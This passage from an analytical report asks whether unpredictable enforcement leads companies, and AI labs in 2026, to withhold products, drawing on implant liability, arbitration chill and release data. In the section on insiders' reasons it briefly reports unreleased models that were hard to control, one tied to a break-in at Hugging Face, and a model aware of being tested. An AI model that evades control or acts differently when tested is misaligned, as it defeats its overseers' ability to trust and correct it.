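which is highest when p = (1 + l)/2. With no legal risk the supplier charges 0.5 and half the implant makers buy. If l rises to 0.6, it charges 0.8 and only a fifth of them buy. Once l reaches 1, no price is worth charging, and the supplier leaves the market. DuPont could leave cheaply, because it sold the same materials to carmakers, textile companies and many others.

To measure the harm to innovation, Galasso and Luo used American medical device patents with application dates from 1985 to 1995. They identified narrow patent categories in which at least 80% of patents concerned implants, and compared these with categories for other medical devices. They left out jaw and breast implants because patients' alarm or the failures themselves might have reduced innovation there.

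The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990. If implant categories had kept pace with the other group afterwards, they would have averaged 1.54 patents a year. They averaged 0.56 fewer, a shortfall of 36%. The gap widened as more suppliers withdrew. Some companies may have moved their research from implants to other devices, which would exaggerate the fall, but Galasso and Luo calculate that this could explain at most 17% of it. New FDA applications for implants also fell relative to those for other high-risk devices.

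American implant makers cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States. Both faced American liability law on their US sales, so the difference suggests that the loss of materials caused much of the cutback. The suppliers kept patenting new plastics at about the same rate as before.

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protected suppliers from liability if their materials were sound and they had no part in designing or making the implant. The Act also let suppliers ask a court to dismiss a case early. Four or five years later, implant patenting had returned to its earlier level relative to other devices. It didn't rise above that level to make up for the lost years, which suggests that companies had abandoned some inventions.

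The recovery is weaker evidence than the fall. Implant makers had also been finding new suppliers and offering to cover the old ones' legal costs, and the difference between the periods before and after the Act is only marginally statistically significant. Suppliers already had some protection under common law, and DuPont had won at trial without the Act, so the Act's main benefit may have been to make that protection quicker and more certain.

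The suppliers withdrew to avoid liability after the fact, which is closer to the claim about secrecy than a slow approval is. But they had almost nothing to gain from the market, while a lab that depends on customers' money has much more to lose by withdrawing its best model. The lab would be more like DuPont if its internal use of the model became so valuable that public sales hardly mattered, as Patel expects.

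Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where the same thing could happen, because many small start-ups depend on a few large suppliers. For example, a cloud company that feared lawsuits over a model might refuse to host it, which would keep the model off the market even if its developer wanted to release it.

### Inventing without launching

The fall in implant patents shows that companies invented less, or at least patented less. It doesn't show that they made new implants and hid them. A later paper by Galasso and Luo, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, compared lawsuits with product launches at leading device companies. After a lawsuit, both the company being sued and other companies in the same device category became less likely to introduce new products in that category. Neither group slowed its patenting, and launches in other categories did not fall.

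This is the closest medical parallel to a lab that develops a model and does not release it. It also suggests that a penalty can change the behaviour of rivals it did not target, as it would have to for the action against Anthropic to discourage OpenAI or Google. Companies also seem to have taken more care, since Galasso and Luo find that litigation led them to develop safer devices.

Unclear rules may have a similar effect on the path from research to product. In 2007 the FDA released a report on how it would regulate nanomedicine, which uses extremely small particles to diagnose or treat disease. *How does Regulatory Uncertainty Shape the Innovation Process?* argues that the uncertainty that followed slowed the translation of research into technical applications. The slowdown occurred only in emerging topics, where companies presumably had the least precedent to guide them.

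Like the comparison with doctors, this one may understate how readily labs would withhold models, because an unreleased model can still speed up its maker's research, while an unapproved drug or an unlaunched heart valve earns its maker nothing.

Outsiders may also learn less about an unreleased AI model than about an unreleased medical device. Patents are public, so anyone can read about a patented device that never reaches the market, and an approval application gives government reviewers detailed evidence about the product. A lab can keep a model internal without publishing anything comparable. The medical studies measure delay and lost innovation, and offer little evidence about secrecy.

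### Are clear rules more important than lenient ones?

Stern found that approvals became faster when the FDA explained its criteria, which fits Pindyck's case for predictable rules. *What Affects Innovation More*, by Bhattacharya, Hsu and colleagues (2017), supports this case more broadly. Across 43 countries, which policy was in place made no difference to patenting on average, but patenting fell significantly at times of policy uncertainty, and the drop was largest for the most influential inventions. However, the paper uses national elections to measure uncertainty, and these are very different from an unexpected order against one company.

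There is also strong evidence that strictness matters. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied established device types that the FDA moved to a less demanding class. The highest class generally requires clinical evidence, and approval costs a company $75 million on average. In the middle class, a company usually has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which costs $24 million on average. Devices that moved from the highest class to the middle one had 140% to 315% more patent filings and FDA submissions than similar devices. The easier route may also have been more predictable, since an existing product gives a company something definite to match, but the fall in cost was large in itself.

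Rogers also followed devices that moved from the middle class to the lowest, where companies generally only have to register their facilities. Without the review, these companies were more exposed to lawsuits, because they could no longer point to FDA clearance in their defence. Yet 72% more new companies entered the market. Serious adverse events fell, mainly among products from larger companies, which had more to lose in court. The threat of lawsuits seems to have made companies more careful without driving them away, although the easier entry rules would have hidden some avoidance of the market.

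Lawsuits do not always discourage innovation either. Galasso and Luo cite Viscusi and Moore's finding that, among large American firms in the 1980s, those with higher liability insurance costs spent proportionately more on research. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to invent safer products. In earlier work, Galasso and Luo found that device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' malpractice liability, perhaps because doctors then had less reason to buy devices that prevent injuries.

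Strict testing can enlarge a market, because customers are more willing to use a product that someone has checked. Matthew Grennan and Robert Town compared heart stents in the United States and Europe. In an LSE blog summary, they estimate that the stent market would shrink significantly without any European testing, and that patients benefit from the extra tests the United States requires. AI customers might likewise value a model more after a demanding test.

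The implant case can't show whether clarity or leniency matters more, because the lawsuits raised both the expected cost of supplying implant makers and the uncertainty about that cost, and the 1998 Act then reduced both. Galasso and Luo deliberately leave open how much each contributed. Isolating the effect of unpredictability would require finding companies whose average penalty stayed the same while the size or timing of penalties became harder to predict.

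Clearer rules therefore probably speed up launches, but they don't make compliance affordable. A lab could fully understand a published standard and still keep its model internal because meeting the standard would cost more than the sales were worth. Publishing criteria has the more modest advantage that it can help companies without lowering the safety standard.

Unclear rules may also affect careful companies more than careless ones. In interviews for *Stuck in translation*, a study of digital health, some participants said that drug companies held back when they did not know which rules applied, while many start-ups launched without first contacting a regulator. If AI companies behave the same way, unpredictable enforcement would keep some cautious labs' models off the market, and a larger share of the models available to customers would come from less cautious labs.

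## Do governments and companies retreat when rulings are hard to predict?

Governments can face unpredictable penalties too. More than 3,000 treaties protect companies that invest abroad, and most let a foreign investor claim damages from a government before a panel of private arbitrators, a process called investor-state dispute settlement (ISDS). Regulatory chill occurs when a government drops, delays or weakens a justified rule because it fears such a claim. Iberrakene, Lopez Forero and Renard (2026) warn in the Banque de France's bulletin that regulatory chill may hinder climate policy, because a government that ends a fossil fuel contract early may owe the investor compensation.

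In these disputes the regulator faces the penalty, and it can't regulate in secret, because a pollution limit has no effect if nobody knows about it. The evidence on regulatory chill can therefore show whether uncertain rulings make an organisation hold back, but not whether they make a company hide what it has built. The American companies that left public view after a 2002 law tightened financial reporting are a closer parallel for hiding.

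### Why arbitration is hard to predict

The investor and the state each choose one arbitrator, then agree on a third or let an institution choose. The panel can't strike down a law, but it can award compensation. *Political Risk and International Investment Law* (Moehlecke and Wellhausen, 2022) reports that 44% of the 203 awards in a United Nations database were between $10 million and $100 million, and that about a dozen were $1 billion or more. Governments spend nearly $5 million on an average case, and often pay part of that themselves even when they win.

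The treaties promise investors such things as "fair and equitable treatment". Arbitrators interpret these phrases without binding precedents, and nobody can appeal their rulings on the substance. *Does investor-state dispute settlement lead to regulatory chill?*, a draft paper by Berge and Berger (2019), describes an extreme example. The American businessman Ronald Lauder brought two claims against the Czech Republic over the same television station, one in his own name and one through his Dutch company. The facts were the same and the two treaties had similar wording, so no government lawyer could have predicted from the treaties that the two tribunals would come to opposite conclusions, as they did in September 2001.

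However, the procedure is gentler than the one Anthropic faced. Cases in Berge and Berger's data took 3.8 years on average, which gave governments plenty of time to prepare a defence.

### Three kinds of regulatory chill

Tienhaara (2011), in *Regulatory Chill and the Threat of Arbitration*, complained that legal scholars had often dismissed regulatory chill prematurely, and argued that the subject needed the methods of political science. Tienhaara (2017), in *Regulatory Chill in a Warming World*, then separated three kinds:

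- Internalization chill: officials think about possible claims before they draft any rule, and avoid ideas that might provoke one.
- Threat chill: a government drops or weakens a particular proposal after an investor threatens to sue.
- Cross-border chill: a government delays a rule because an investor has sued another country over a similar one.

Cross-border chill is the closest to the idea that the action against Anthropic might discourage OpenAI or Google from releasing models.

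Most of the published examples concern threats of arbitration. Indonesia allowed open-pit mining in protected forests after mining companies threatened arbitration. Its environment minister had feared claims larger than the country could pay. Ghana let a few companies mine in protected forests despite a moratorium. People in Ghana at the time said the government worried more about how arbitration would harm its reputation than about losing, so even a case it expected to win could have deterred it.

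Other governments did not retreat. Berge and Berger note that Canada and the United States kept their bans on harmful chemicals while investors challenged them, and that South Africa kept its affirmative action policies despite a claim from an Italian mining company.

An investor can profit from cross-border chill even if it loses its case. Suppose a lawsuit costs a company $10 million and leads ten other countries to delay a law by a year, and each delay preserves $3 million of profit. The company ends up $20 million ahead. Tienhaara suspects that Dow AgroSciences had a similar aim when it challenged Quebec's ban on a lawn pesticide. It asked for only CAD$2 million, less than an average case costs to fight, while other Canadian provinces and cities were considering similar bans. If that was the plan, it failed, and Ontario passed its own ban in 2008.

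Tienhaara predicts that fossil fuel companies will use the same tactic against climate policy. As of 2017, however, no investor was known to have formally challenged the introduction of a carbon tax or an emissions trading scheme. Tienhaara's explanation is that lobbying had worked so well that the companies had nothing worth suing over. That may be right, but it makes the prediction hard to disprove, because it would fit with either many lawsuits or none.

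### Waiting for the tobacco rulings

The best evidence that uncertainty causes delay comes from tobacco. Philip Morris brought claims against Uruguay and Australia over their strict cigarette packaging rules. New Zealand was also considering plain packaging, and in 2013 a government representative cited the legal challenges in Australia as a risk to manage. New Zealand passed its law in September 2016, after Australia had won.

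One country's delay could have many causes, so Carolina Moehlecke's dissertation, *Information and risk*, tracked anti-smoking policies month by month in 95 countries from 1973 to 2016. While companies' lawsuits against some of these policies were under way, those policies spread more slowly than comparable unchallenged ones. Interviews and documents showed that governments with little experience of arbitration had chosen to wait for more information. Once they had it, developed countries decided they could bear the risk of a lawsuit and promptly adopted the policies, but developing countries did not.

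This fits Bernanke's account of waiting for information. The ability to bear a loss also mattered, since rich and poor countries made different decisions with the same information. A later article by Moehlecke, summarised by Moehlecke and Wellhausen, found that the deterrent effect applied only to the challenged policy and was brief, although it lasted longer in developing countries.

The finding applies to AI labs only if they have a ruling to wait for. Governments knew that two tribunals would eventually rule on tobacco packaging, whereas Anthropic and the US government settled their dispute by negotiating.

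Sceptics see the tobacco cases as evidence against regulatory chill. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *After Philipp Morris II the regulatory chill argument failed yet again* (2016) points out that Philip Morris lost both times and that Uruguay's rules stayed in place. Tienhaara answers this kind of argument by noting that the tribunal in the Australian case rejected it on jurisdiction, so it never decided whether plain packaging broke the treaty. Tienhaara adds that Uruguay's government has admitted it could not have defended itself without money from a foundation set up by Michael Bloomberg. What other governments did while the cases were pending matters more to the question of retreat than who won, and Moehlecke's data show that they slowed down.

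### What officials say about their own decisions

Gus Van Harten and Dayna Nadine Scott interviewed 51 policy insiders, mainly about environmental decisions in Ontario. In *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals*, written for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, they report that ministries had changed their decision-making to account for trade and investment claims. One lawyer in an environment-related ministry reviewed one to four proposals a year for compliance with trade agreements. In another large province, a team of a dozen did hundreds of these reviews.

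One early case seems to have had a large effect. In the late 1990s, the Ethyl Corporation surprised Canada's federal government with a claim under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). A former trade adviser recalled that the claim "really spooked officials", who came to believe that Canada would lose whatever it tried. Bernanke's urn example would predict such a reaction to a first case.

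Côté (2018), in *A chilling effect?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion after interviewing more than 100 Canadian officials. She reports that regulators were generally unaware of investment treaties and rarely considered them when writing rules, even though Canada had faced many NAFTA cases.

Both can be right, because officials in the same government may differ in how much they know about ISDS. Côté did find more awareness among senior officials and in agencies that had been through a dispute. A scientist drafting a pesticide rule may never have heard of ISDS, while a government lawyer removes the part that might provoke a claim. A former adviser to Ontario's cabinet told Van Harten and Scott that an average minister would probably deny any legal chill, because the affected proposals never reach the minister. An honest government lawyer, the adviser said, would admit it. Researchers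 who ask why an AI lab held back a model might likewise get different answers from its engineers and its lawyers.

The Ontario interviews also show that a government can go ahead with a policy despite fearing a claim. Several interviewees cited the province's pesticide ban as a case where political commitment outweighed the threat, though most doubted that the ban would have survived without overwhelming public support. Some described a CAD$15 million settlement as "pocket change". An official from an environment-related ministry disagreed, saying that a ministry of that size doesn't want to be responsible for such a bill, whichever budget the money comes from.

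### Does the effect appear across countries?

Interviews and case studies can show that regulatory chill happens, but not how common it is. Berge and Berger counted the environmental laws, policies and regulations that 112 countries issued each year between 1990 and 2017, and compared the counts with 855 investor claims, 133 of which challenged an environmental measure. They compared each country with itself over time, so permanent differences between countries could not distort the result.

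Their main test can be written in simplified form as

log R = a + bP + cPK + other influences,

where R is the number of environmental rules a country issues in a year, P is the number of claims pending against it, and K is an index of how capable its bureaucracy is, running from about −2 to 2. One more pending claim changes log R by b + cK. If c is negative, pending claims reduce rule-making more, or increase it less, in countries with more capable bureaucracies.

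The 2019 draft of *Do investor-state dispute settlement cases influence domestic environmental regulation?* (Berge and Berger, 2021) found no overall effect from either pending or lost claims. But the relationship between pending claims and new rules became more negative as bureaucratic capacity (K) rose. Pending claims were associated with fewer new rules where K was about 1.5 or higher, and only seven countries averaged above that level: the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Austria, Germany, the United States and Belgium. In countries with weak bureaucracies, such as Venezuela and Egypt, more pending claims were associated with more new rules. The published version also found a more strongly negative relationship in states with capable bureaucracies.

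Berge and Berger had predicted this pattern for capable states. An organised government notices a claim, tells the officials who write similar rules, and pauses those rules while lawyers assess the risk. In a disorganised government, those officials never hear about the claim, so they carry on. Berge and Berger suggest that some regulatory chill may be sound risk management. The leading AI labs have legal departments and regular contacts in Washington, as an organised government does, so they would probably notice a surprising penalty and take it into account.

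The draft also compares uncertainty with known cost, which few studies do. A government doesn't know what a rule might cost while a claim is pending, but has a better idea once it loses. Pending claims were associated with fewer rules, though only in capable states, while lost claims made no measurable difference in rich or poor countries. This mildly supports the idea that uncertainty itself deters regulation.

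I would not rely heavily on this result, because the equation forces the effect of a claim to change in a straight line as capacity rises. A strong increase in rule-making among low-capacity governments can tilt that line and exaggerate the decline among high-capacity ones. The count also gives a sweeping climate law the same weight as a minor permit rule, so a government that weakened every rule without dropping any would seem unaffected. And because each country is compared only with itself, the method misses governments that retreat after watching a neighbour's lawsuit, the pattern Moehlecke found with tobacco.

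Berge and Berger most expected to find chill in environmental policy. Pollution harms a country's inhabitants, while the government pays if it loses a claim, so officials have a fairly strong incentive to back down. An AI lab has more reason to go ahead with a release because it collects the revenue itself.

### The problem of observing what did not happen

A rule that officials never proposed leaves almost no trace. To prove that fear of arbitration prevented it, a researcher would have to show that the government would otherwise have passed it. Investors who threaten to sue usually also lobby, advertise and warn of job losses, and Tienhaara finds it very difficult to separate the effects of these tactics.

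Neither a government that gave in nor the investor that frightened it has much reason to publicize the retreat, so Berge and Berger suspect that the known cases are relatively extreme. Evidence against chill is just as hard to collect. A government that went ahead with a rule stood firm only if it weighed the threat and dismissed it, and it may never have thought about the threat.

Testimony has its own biases. In a Guardian investigation republished by Vote Earth Now, ministers from several countries confirmed that fear of ISDS claims was already shaping environmental laws. Officials might be reluctant to admit that they dropped a good policy out of fear. But a minister who never much wanted the policy could use a foreign lawsuit as an excuse, much as doctors have an interest in blaming lawsuits for unnecessary scans.

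Researchers have the same trouble with AI models that labs never release. An unreleased model is somewhat easier to detect than a rule that was never written, because employees use it, investors hear about it and outside evaluators sometimes test it. But the lab's reason for withholding it is no easier to establish. If a lab decides early on not to prepare a model for customers, researchers may not even have a cancelled launch to ask about.

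Van Harten and Scott infer that governments may react to their first cases in ways that become publicly known, then start vetting proposals internally, which makes later effects harder to see. If labs adapt in the same way, a second or third surprising penalty could produce no visible withdrawals because cautious lawyers had already stopped the riskiest releases. There would probably also be no visible withdrawals if labs had stopped worrying about penalties.

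Researchers usually address this problem with comparison groups. Moehlecke compared challenged policies with unchallenged ones. For AI, one could compare labs that fall under a government's powers with labs that don't, or compare launch dates across jurisdictions, since some AI companies skip or delay launches in particular ones. Economists used this kind of design to study companies that left the American stock market.

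### Companies that go private or go dark

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act made executives certify their companies' accounts and required companies to assess their controls against errors and fraud. A company had two ways to stop reporting to the public and so avoid most of these requirements.

When a company goes private, a buyer or controlling owner acquires the publicly held shares, and trading in them ends. A company with few enough registered shareholders can instead go dark, which means it stops filing reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investors can still trade its shares, usually in a thin market away from the main exchanges. Going dark is more like keeping an AI model internal, because the company carries on much as before while outsiders learn less about it.

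*The Sarbanes-Oxley act and firms' going-private decisions* (Engel, Hayes and Wang, 2007) studied companies that went private between 1998 and May 2005. The number of these deals per quarter rose after the Act. The paper also found significant abnormal returns (share-price movements that the wider market doesn't explain) around both the Act's passage and companies' announcements that they would go private.

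The rise after 2002 may have had causes other than the Act, such as cheap loans, which make buyouts easier everywhere. *SOX and Going-Private Decisions* (Kamar, 2009) explains that many earlier studies struggled to rule out such causes. Kamar and two colleagues used foreign companies, which the Act did not cover, as a comparison. For each takeover of a publicly traded company, they checked whether the buyer was private or publicly traded. Suppose private buyers' share of American takeovers rose from 20% to 30% after the Act, while their share of foreign takeovers rose from 20% to 25%. The method would attribute only the extra 5 percentage points to the Act.

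*Going-Private Decisions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, by Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley, concluded that the Act probably led small companies to leave the public market in the year after Congress passed it, but appears to have had little effect on larger ones. This is probably because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If new controls and audits cost $1 million a year, they take half the profit of a company that earns $2 million, but only 0.2% of the profit of one that earns $500 million. The large company also gains more from being able to sell shares to the public.

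Christian Leuz, Alexander Triantis and Tracy Yue Wang studied going dark separately in a 2008 paper. They attributed a jump in the number of companies going dark largely to the Act, and found that share prices fell substantially when companies did so. If going dark had only saved shareholders the cost of compliance, prices should have risen. Many of the companies were in distress or had poor prospects, so investors may have taken the decision as bad news about the business. But Leuz and colleagues also found signs that controlling insiders wanted less outside scrutiny to protect benefits they drew from the company, especially where governance was weak.

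Those insiders could cite the Act as a respectable reason for doing something they may have wanted to do anyway. An AI lab could likewise blame erratic regulators for keeping a model internal when it mainly wanted to stay ahead of competitors or avoid awkward questions about safety. Its public explanation would then be poor evidence of its motive.

The exits after 2002 show that some companies will give up public access to avoid a legal burden. But that burden was mostly a known compliance cost. Uncertainty may have contributed, since companies were still finding out in the first year how large the cost would be. Nobody feared, though, that the SEC would shut down a company that had followed the rules. The companies that left were also mostly small, while the frontier labs are among the largest private businesses in the world.

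Leaving the market doesn't always end a company's obligations. If a company's buyer finances the deal with publicly registered bonds, the company still has to file reports. Similarly, Anthropic's Mythos 5 still fell under the June directive even though it was deployed privately. A company that goes dark must also notify the SEC, so investors at least know when the reports will stop.

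## Have AI labs held models back, and was enforcement the reason?

AI labs have often held models back from the public for weeks or months. Most of the evidence points to reasons other than fear of unpredictable enforcement. The clearest cases of companies withholding AI products because they couldn't predict what a regulator would do come from the European Union. Those companies went on selling the same products elsewhere.

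### The release record

Labs seldom say when their staff began using a model, so the second column of this table has many gaps.

| Model | First internal use | Private access | Public release | Reason given for delay or limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model | By July 2025 | None known | Not for months, OpenAI said | Experimental research model |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Late February 2026 (early version) | 7 April 2026 | Never in this form | Skill at cyberattacks |
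| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Unknown | Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, offline from 12 June to 1 July | Government directive |
| GPT-5.6 | Unknown | Late June 2026 | By autumn 2026 | Government request |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Unknown | Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 | Fable 5.1 in September 2026 | Misuse (Mythos only) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Unknown | By autumn 2026 | None known |
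| OpenAI model behind hundreds of proofs | By October 2026 | None known | None by early December 2026 | None specific to this model |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Unknown | Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 | Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 | Misuse (Mythos only) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Unknown | Unknown | November 2026 | None known |
| "Research" Claude behind the Riemann proof | By November 2026 | None known | None by early December 2026 | None specific to this model |
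| Gemini 4 | Unknown | Unknown | By December 2026 | None known |

Labs were holding models back well before the events of 2026. In July 2025, OpenAI's olympiad model reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. OpenAI launched GPT-5 a few weeks later but planned to withhold the olympiad model, which was better at mathematics, for months. AI Frontiers described this as normal practice.

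In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to its Project Glasswing partners, which gave them time to fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. AI Frontiers had recommended using a delay this way seven months earlier, and called it an "adaptation buffer".

The public eventually got much of what Anthropic had held back. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports the company's pretraining losses. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, which it learns to do in the first stage of training. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 had the same loss, 0.250. A commenter on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) concluded that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, came from a single pretraining run.

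If so, customers waited about fifteen weeks after most staff got access to an early version. Anthropic spent part of that time on safeguards. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards.

### How large is the release gap?

The best measurements cover Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a chart that places the company's internal and public models on one scale, the Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index to combine results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In simplified form,

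expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.1, a model five points more capable should score 62%.

Epoch AI estimates these quantities from 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Results on some of the benchmarks are enough to place a model on the scale. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and connects to Epoch's data through only a few shared results. Scores on the two indexes are therefore not interchangeable. For example, Fable 5.1 scores 164 on Epoch's index and 174.6 on Anthropic's.

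Brinton used METR's chart to calculate the gap between Anthropic's best internal and best public model for each day from late February to late September 2026. The gap averaged 5.4 points if Fable 5 counts as unavailable during its suspension, and apparently 4.5 if it does not. The suspension therefore accounts for about 0.9 points, or a sixth of the 5.4-point gap.

Fable 5 was offline for only 18 of roughly 210 days, so the best public score must have been about 10 points lower during that time to move the average by 0.9. But most of the gap existed on days when no government order kept a model from the public.

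Points on the index have no natural meaning, but they can be converted into time. Epoch AI found that the best public score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 5 points is a little over four months of progress. Anthropic's public models improved faster, from 169.9 for Fable 5 in June to 179.4 for Fable 5.2 in November. At that pace, 5 points is less than three months.

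Kaplan's charts bring the comparison up to date. The scores below appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the charts.

| Internal model, 2026 | Score | Public model for comparison | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 175.8 | Fable 5 | 169.9 | 5.9 |
| September | 181.8 | Opus 5.5 | 177.4 | 4.4 |
| November | 186.3 | Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | 6.9 |

The gap jumps when staff get a new model and shrinks when customers get one. Fable 5.1, for instance, came within 1.2 points of the August internal model. The November gap is larger than Brinton's average, but it is a single reading taken soon after a new internal model appeared, so it can't establish that the gap is widening over time.

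The length of the delay is harder to determine. Opus 5.5 overtook the August internal model on the index in September, about a month later. Fable 5.2, in November, was the first public model to beat it on pretraining loss. Loss is less useful here because it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, for example, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index.

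A growing gap wouldn't prove that labs had become more reluctant to release models either, because the gap also grows when scores rise faster. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. If a lab always releases its models three months late, the gap is 3.5 points when scores rise 14 points a year and almost 7 points when they rise 1.9 times as fast.

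The scores have other weaknesses. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR worked from Anthropic's records and interviews with its staff, and did not try the unreleased models itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning models already get most of the questions right. METR also cautioned that Anthropic may have fitted its models too closely to the tests, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

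Much less is known about OpenAI's gap. Its unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732 on the company's own code, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but Anthropic had no index score for the unreleased model. No comparable figures for Google have come out.

### Does the timing fit the June directive?

A gap between public and internal models already existed in early spring 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would take. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, for the month to 16 March, METR put the best public models at about 12 hours and thought internal ones were probably at 16 hours or more. The public estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 61 hours. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview three weeks after that period ended. If fear of enforcement were the main reason labs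 held models back, they should have done so more after 12 June than before.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is weak support for the claim. The company may already have had reason to fear the government in April because of it, but keeping Mythos from the public would not have protected Anthropic in that dispute.

Anthropic kept releasing models after the directive. It put Fable 5 back on sale the day after the controls ended. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) announced the next version in September, at an estimated 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work billed by the token (a small unit of text). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed in November with another price cut. A company trying to reduce its exposure to customers would be unlikely to cut the price of its best public model twice in five months.

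Mythos also became easier to obtain. In June only a few trusted Glasswing partners had it. By November any organisation doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply through programmes Anthropic had recently expanded.

There is also no clear increase in delays. Before the directive, customers waited about fifteen weeks for a public version of Mythos. Afterwards, a public model overtook the August internal model within about a month, though none had matched the September internal model by early December. These are only a few cases from one company, and Anthropic might have released the September model sooner if the ban had never happened.

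Continued releases don't prove that labs are indifferent to erratic penalties. Other labs may have concluded from Anthropic's 18 days offline that a ban is survivable. A six-month ban or a prosecution could have led them to a different conclusion.

OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 comes closest to the predicted shift toward private deployment, although officials had asked for it. OpenAI may have agreed to this voluntary request partly because it had seen Anthropic penalized. Unpredictable enforcement could plausibly push labs toward private deployment in this way, but OpenAI's limited release was temporary.

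### What reasons do insiders give?

On 24 November, Mills reported for Axios on a debate over whether labs should reserve frontier models for internal use. The debate also covers whether Anthropic and OpenAI should stop training new ones, as some people want. One suggested compromise is for a lab to keep the model internal and sell products for business, science and mathematics that rely on it.

The main reason the sources gave was safety. They said some unreleased models were hard or impossible to control in internal tests. One researcher feared that models smarter than their makers would "be able to trick us successfully". Unreleased models had already caused some of the industry's worst incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

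The two companies' recent actions are partly consistent with this account. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks so that staff could work on security and on making models behave as intended. Fear of penalties for releasing a model would not, by itself, give a lab a reason to postpone building one.

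Anthropic's test results complicate the safety explanation. Kaplan compared four public models that had gone through the same later stages of training. The largest, Fable 5.2, had the best behaviour score, 2.67 (lower is better), while the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19. More capable models are therefore not always worse behaved. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may partly explain its score. The comparison also leaves out the unreleased models that worry Mills's sources.

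Who spoke to Mills also matters, because researchers know how a model behaves in tests, but a company's lawyers and executives know more about its legal fears.

Companies also choose which reasons to make public. Safety is a respectable reason for withholding a model and doesn't offend anyone in government. After June, Anthropic had promised officials close cooperation, so blaming the government for a withheld model would have hurt the company. A lab worried about enforcement might therefore cite safety instead. The two worries also overlap, because a release that helped someone attack a hospital would probably bring lawsuits under any legal system.

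### Misuse, cost, copying and research

Fear of misuse explains well why Anthropic sells Fable to the public but limits Mythos to vetted organisations. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to avoid the government's attention, it probably would not have sold Fable to everyone, since the June directive began with a fault in Fable's safeguards.

Fear of misuse is a weaker explanation for keeping a model from all outsiders. A lab worried about cyberattacks can add classifiers or restrict access to trusted partners, as Anthropic did. It would keep the model entirely internal only if those safeguards were unfinished or it doubted they could ever work.

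The cost of running a model can also keep it from ordinary subscribers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, estimated that one 36-hour research run inside a lab used 31 million tokens, which would cost about $1,250 at the highest list prices. A customer on a $200-a-month plan could use about 3 million tokens in that time. Earlier, CivAI guessed in *AI models are outperforming expectations* that Anthropic and Google had models that could think for much longer than their public ones, and that cost or a shortage of computing power had probably kept them from release.

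Yet a lab can charge per token, as Anthropic does, and let customers decide whether a long run is worth $1,250. Cost alone explains high prices and usage limits better than it explains refusing to sell a model at all. A shortage of computing power is a stronger reason to withhold a model, because chips that are serving customers can't be used for research.

Rivals can partly copy a public model by asking it a very large number of questions and training their own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Keeping the model internal prevents this. AI Frontiers pointed out that a foreign rival who wanted to reach the leading edge would then have to steal the model, instead of waiting months for the public version. Anthropic does worry about helping competitors, and told METR that it had redacted parts of the November assessment to remove "confidential information that could accelerate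 other AI developers". But the redacted information was about its research, and Anthropic has not said that it kept a particular model internal to prevent copying.

Research is the motive most likely to grow. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal October polls that their best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these answers little weight and judged that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Even a doubling is valuable to a lab in a close race.

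A lab can release a model and use it for research at the same time. Withholding the model helps only by keeping it from rivals or by freeing the staff and computing power that a release would take. Fable 5's safeguards team doubled in size, which shows that withholding a model can free a lot of resources. Patel expects labs to be more tempted by those resources as research speeds up.

### Why do labs still release?

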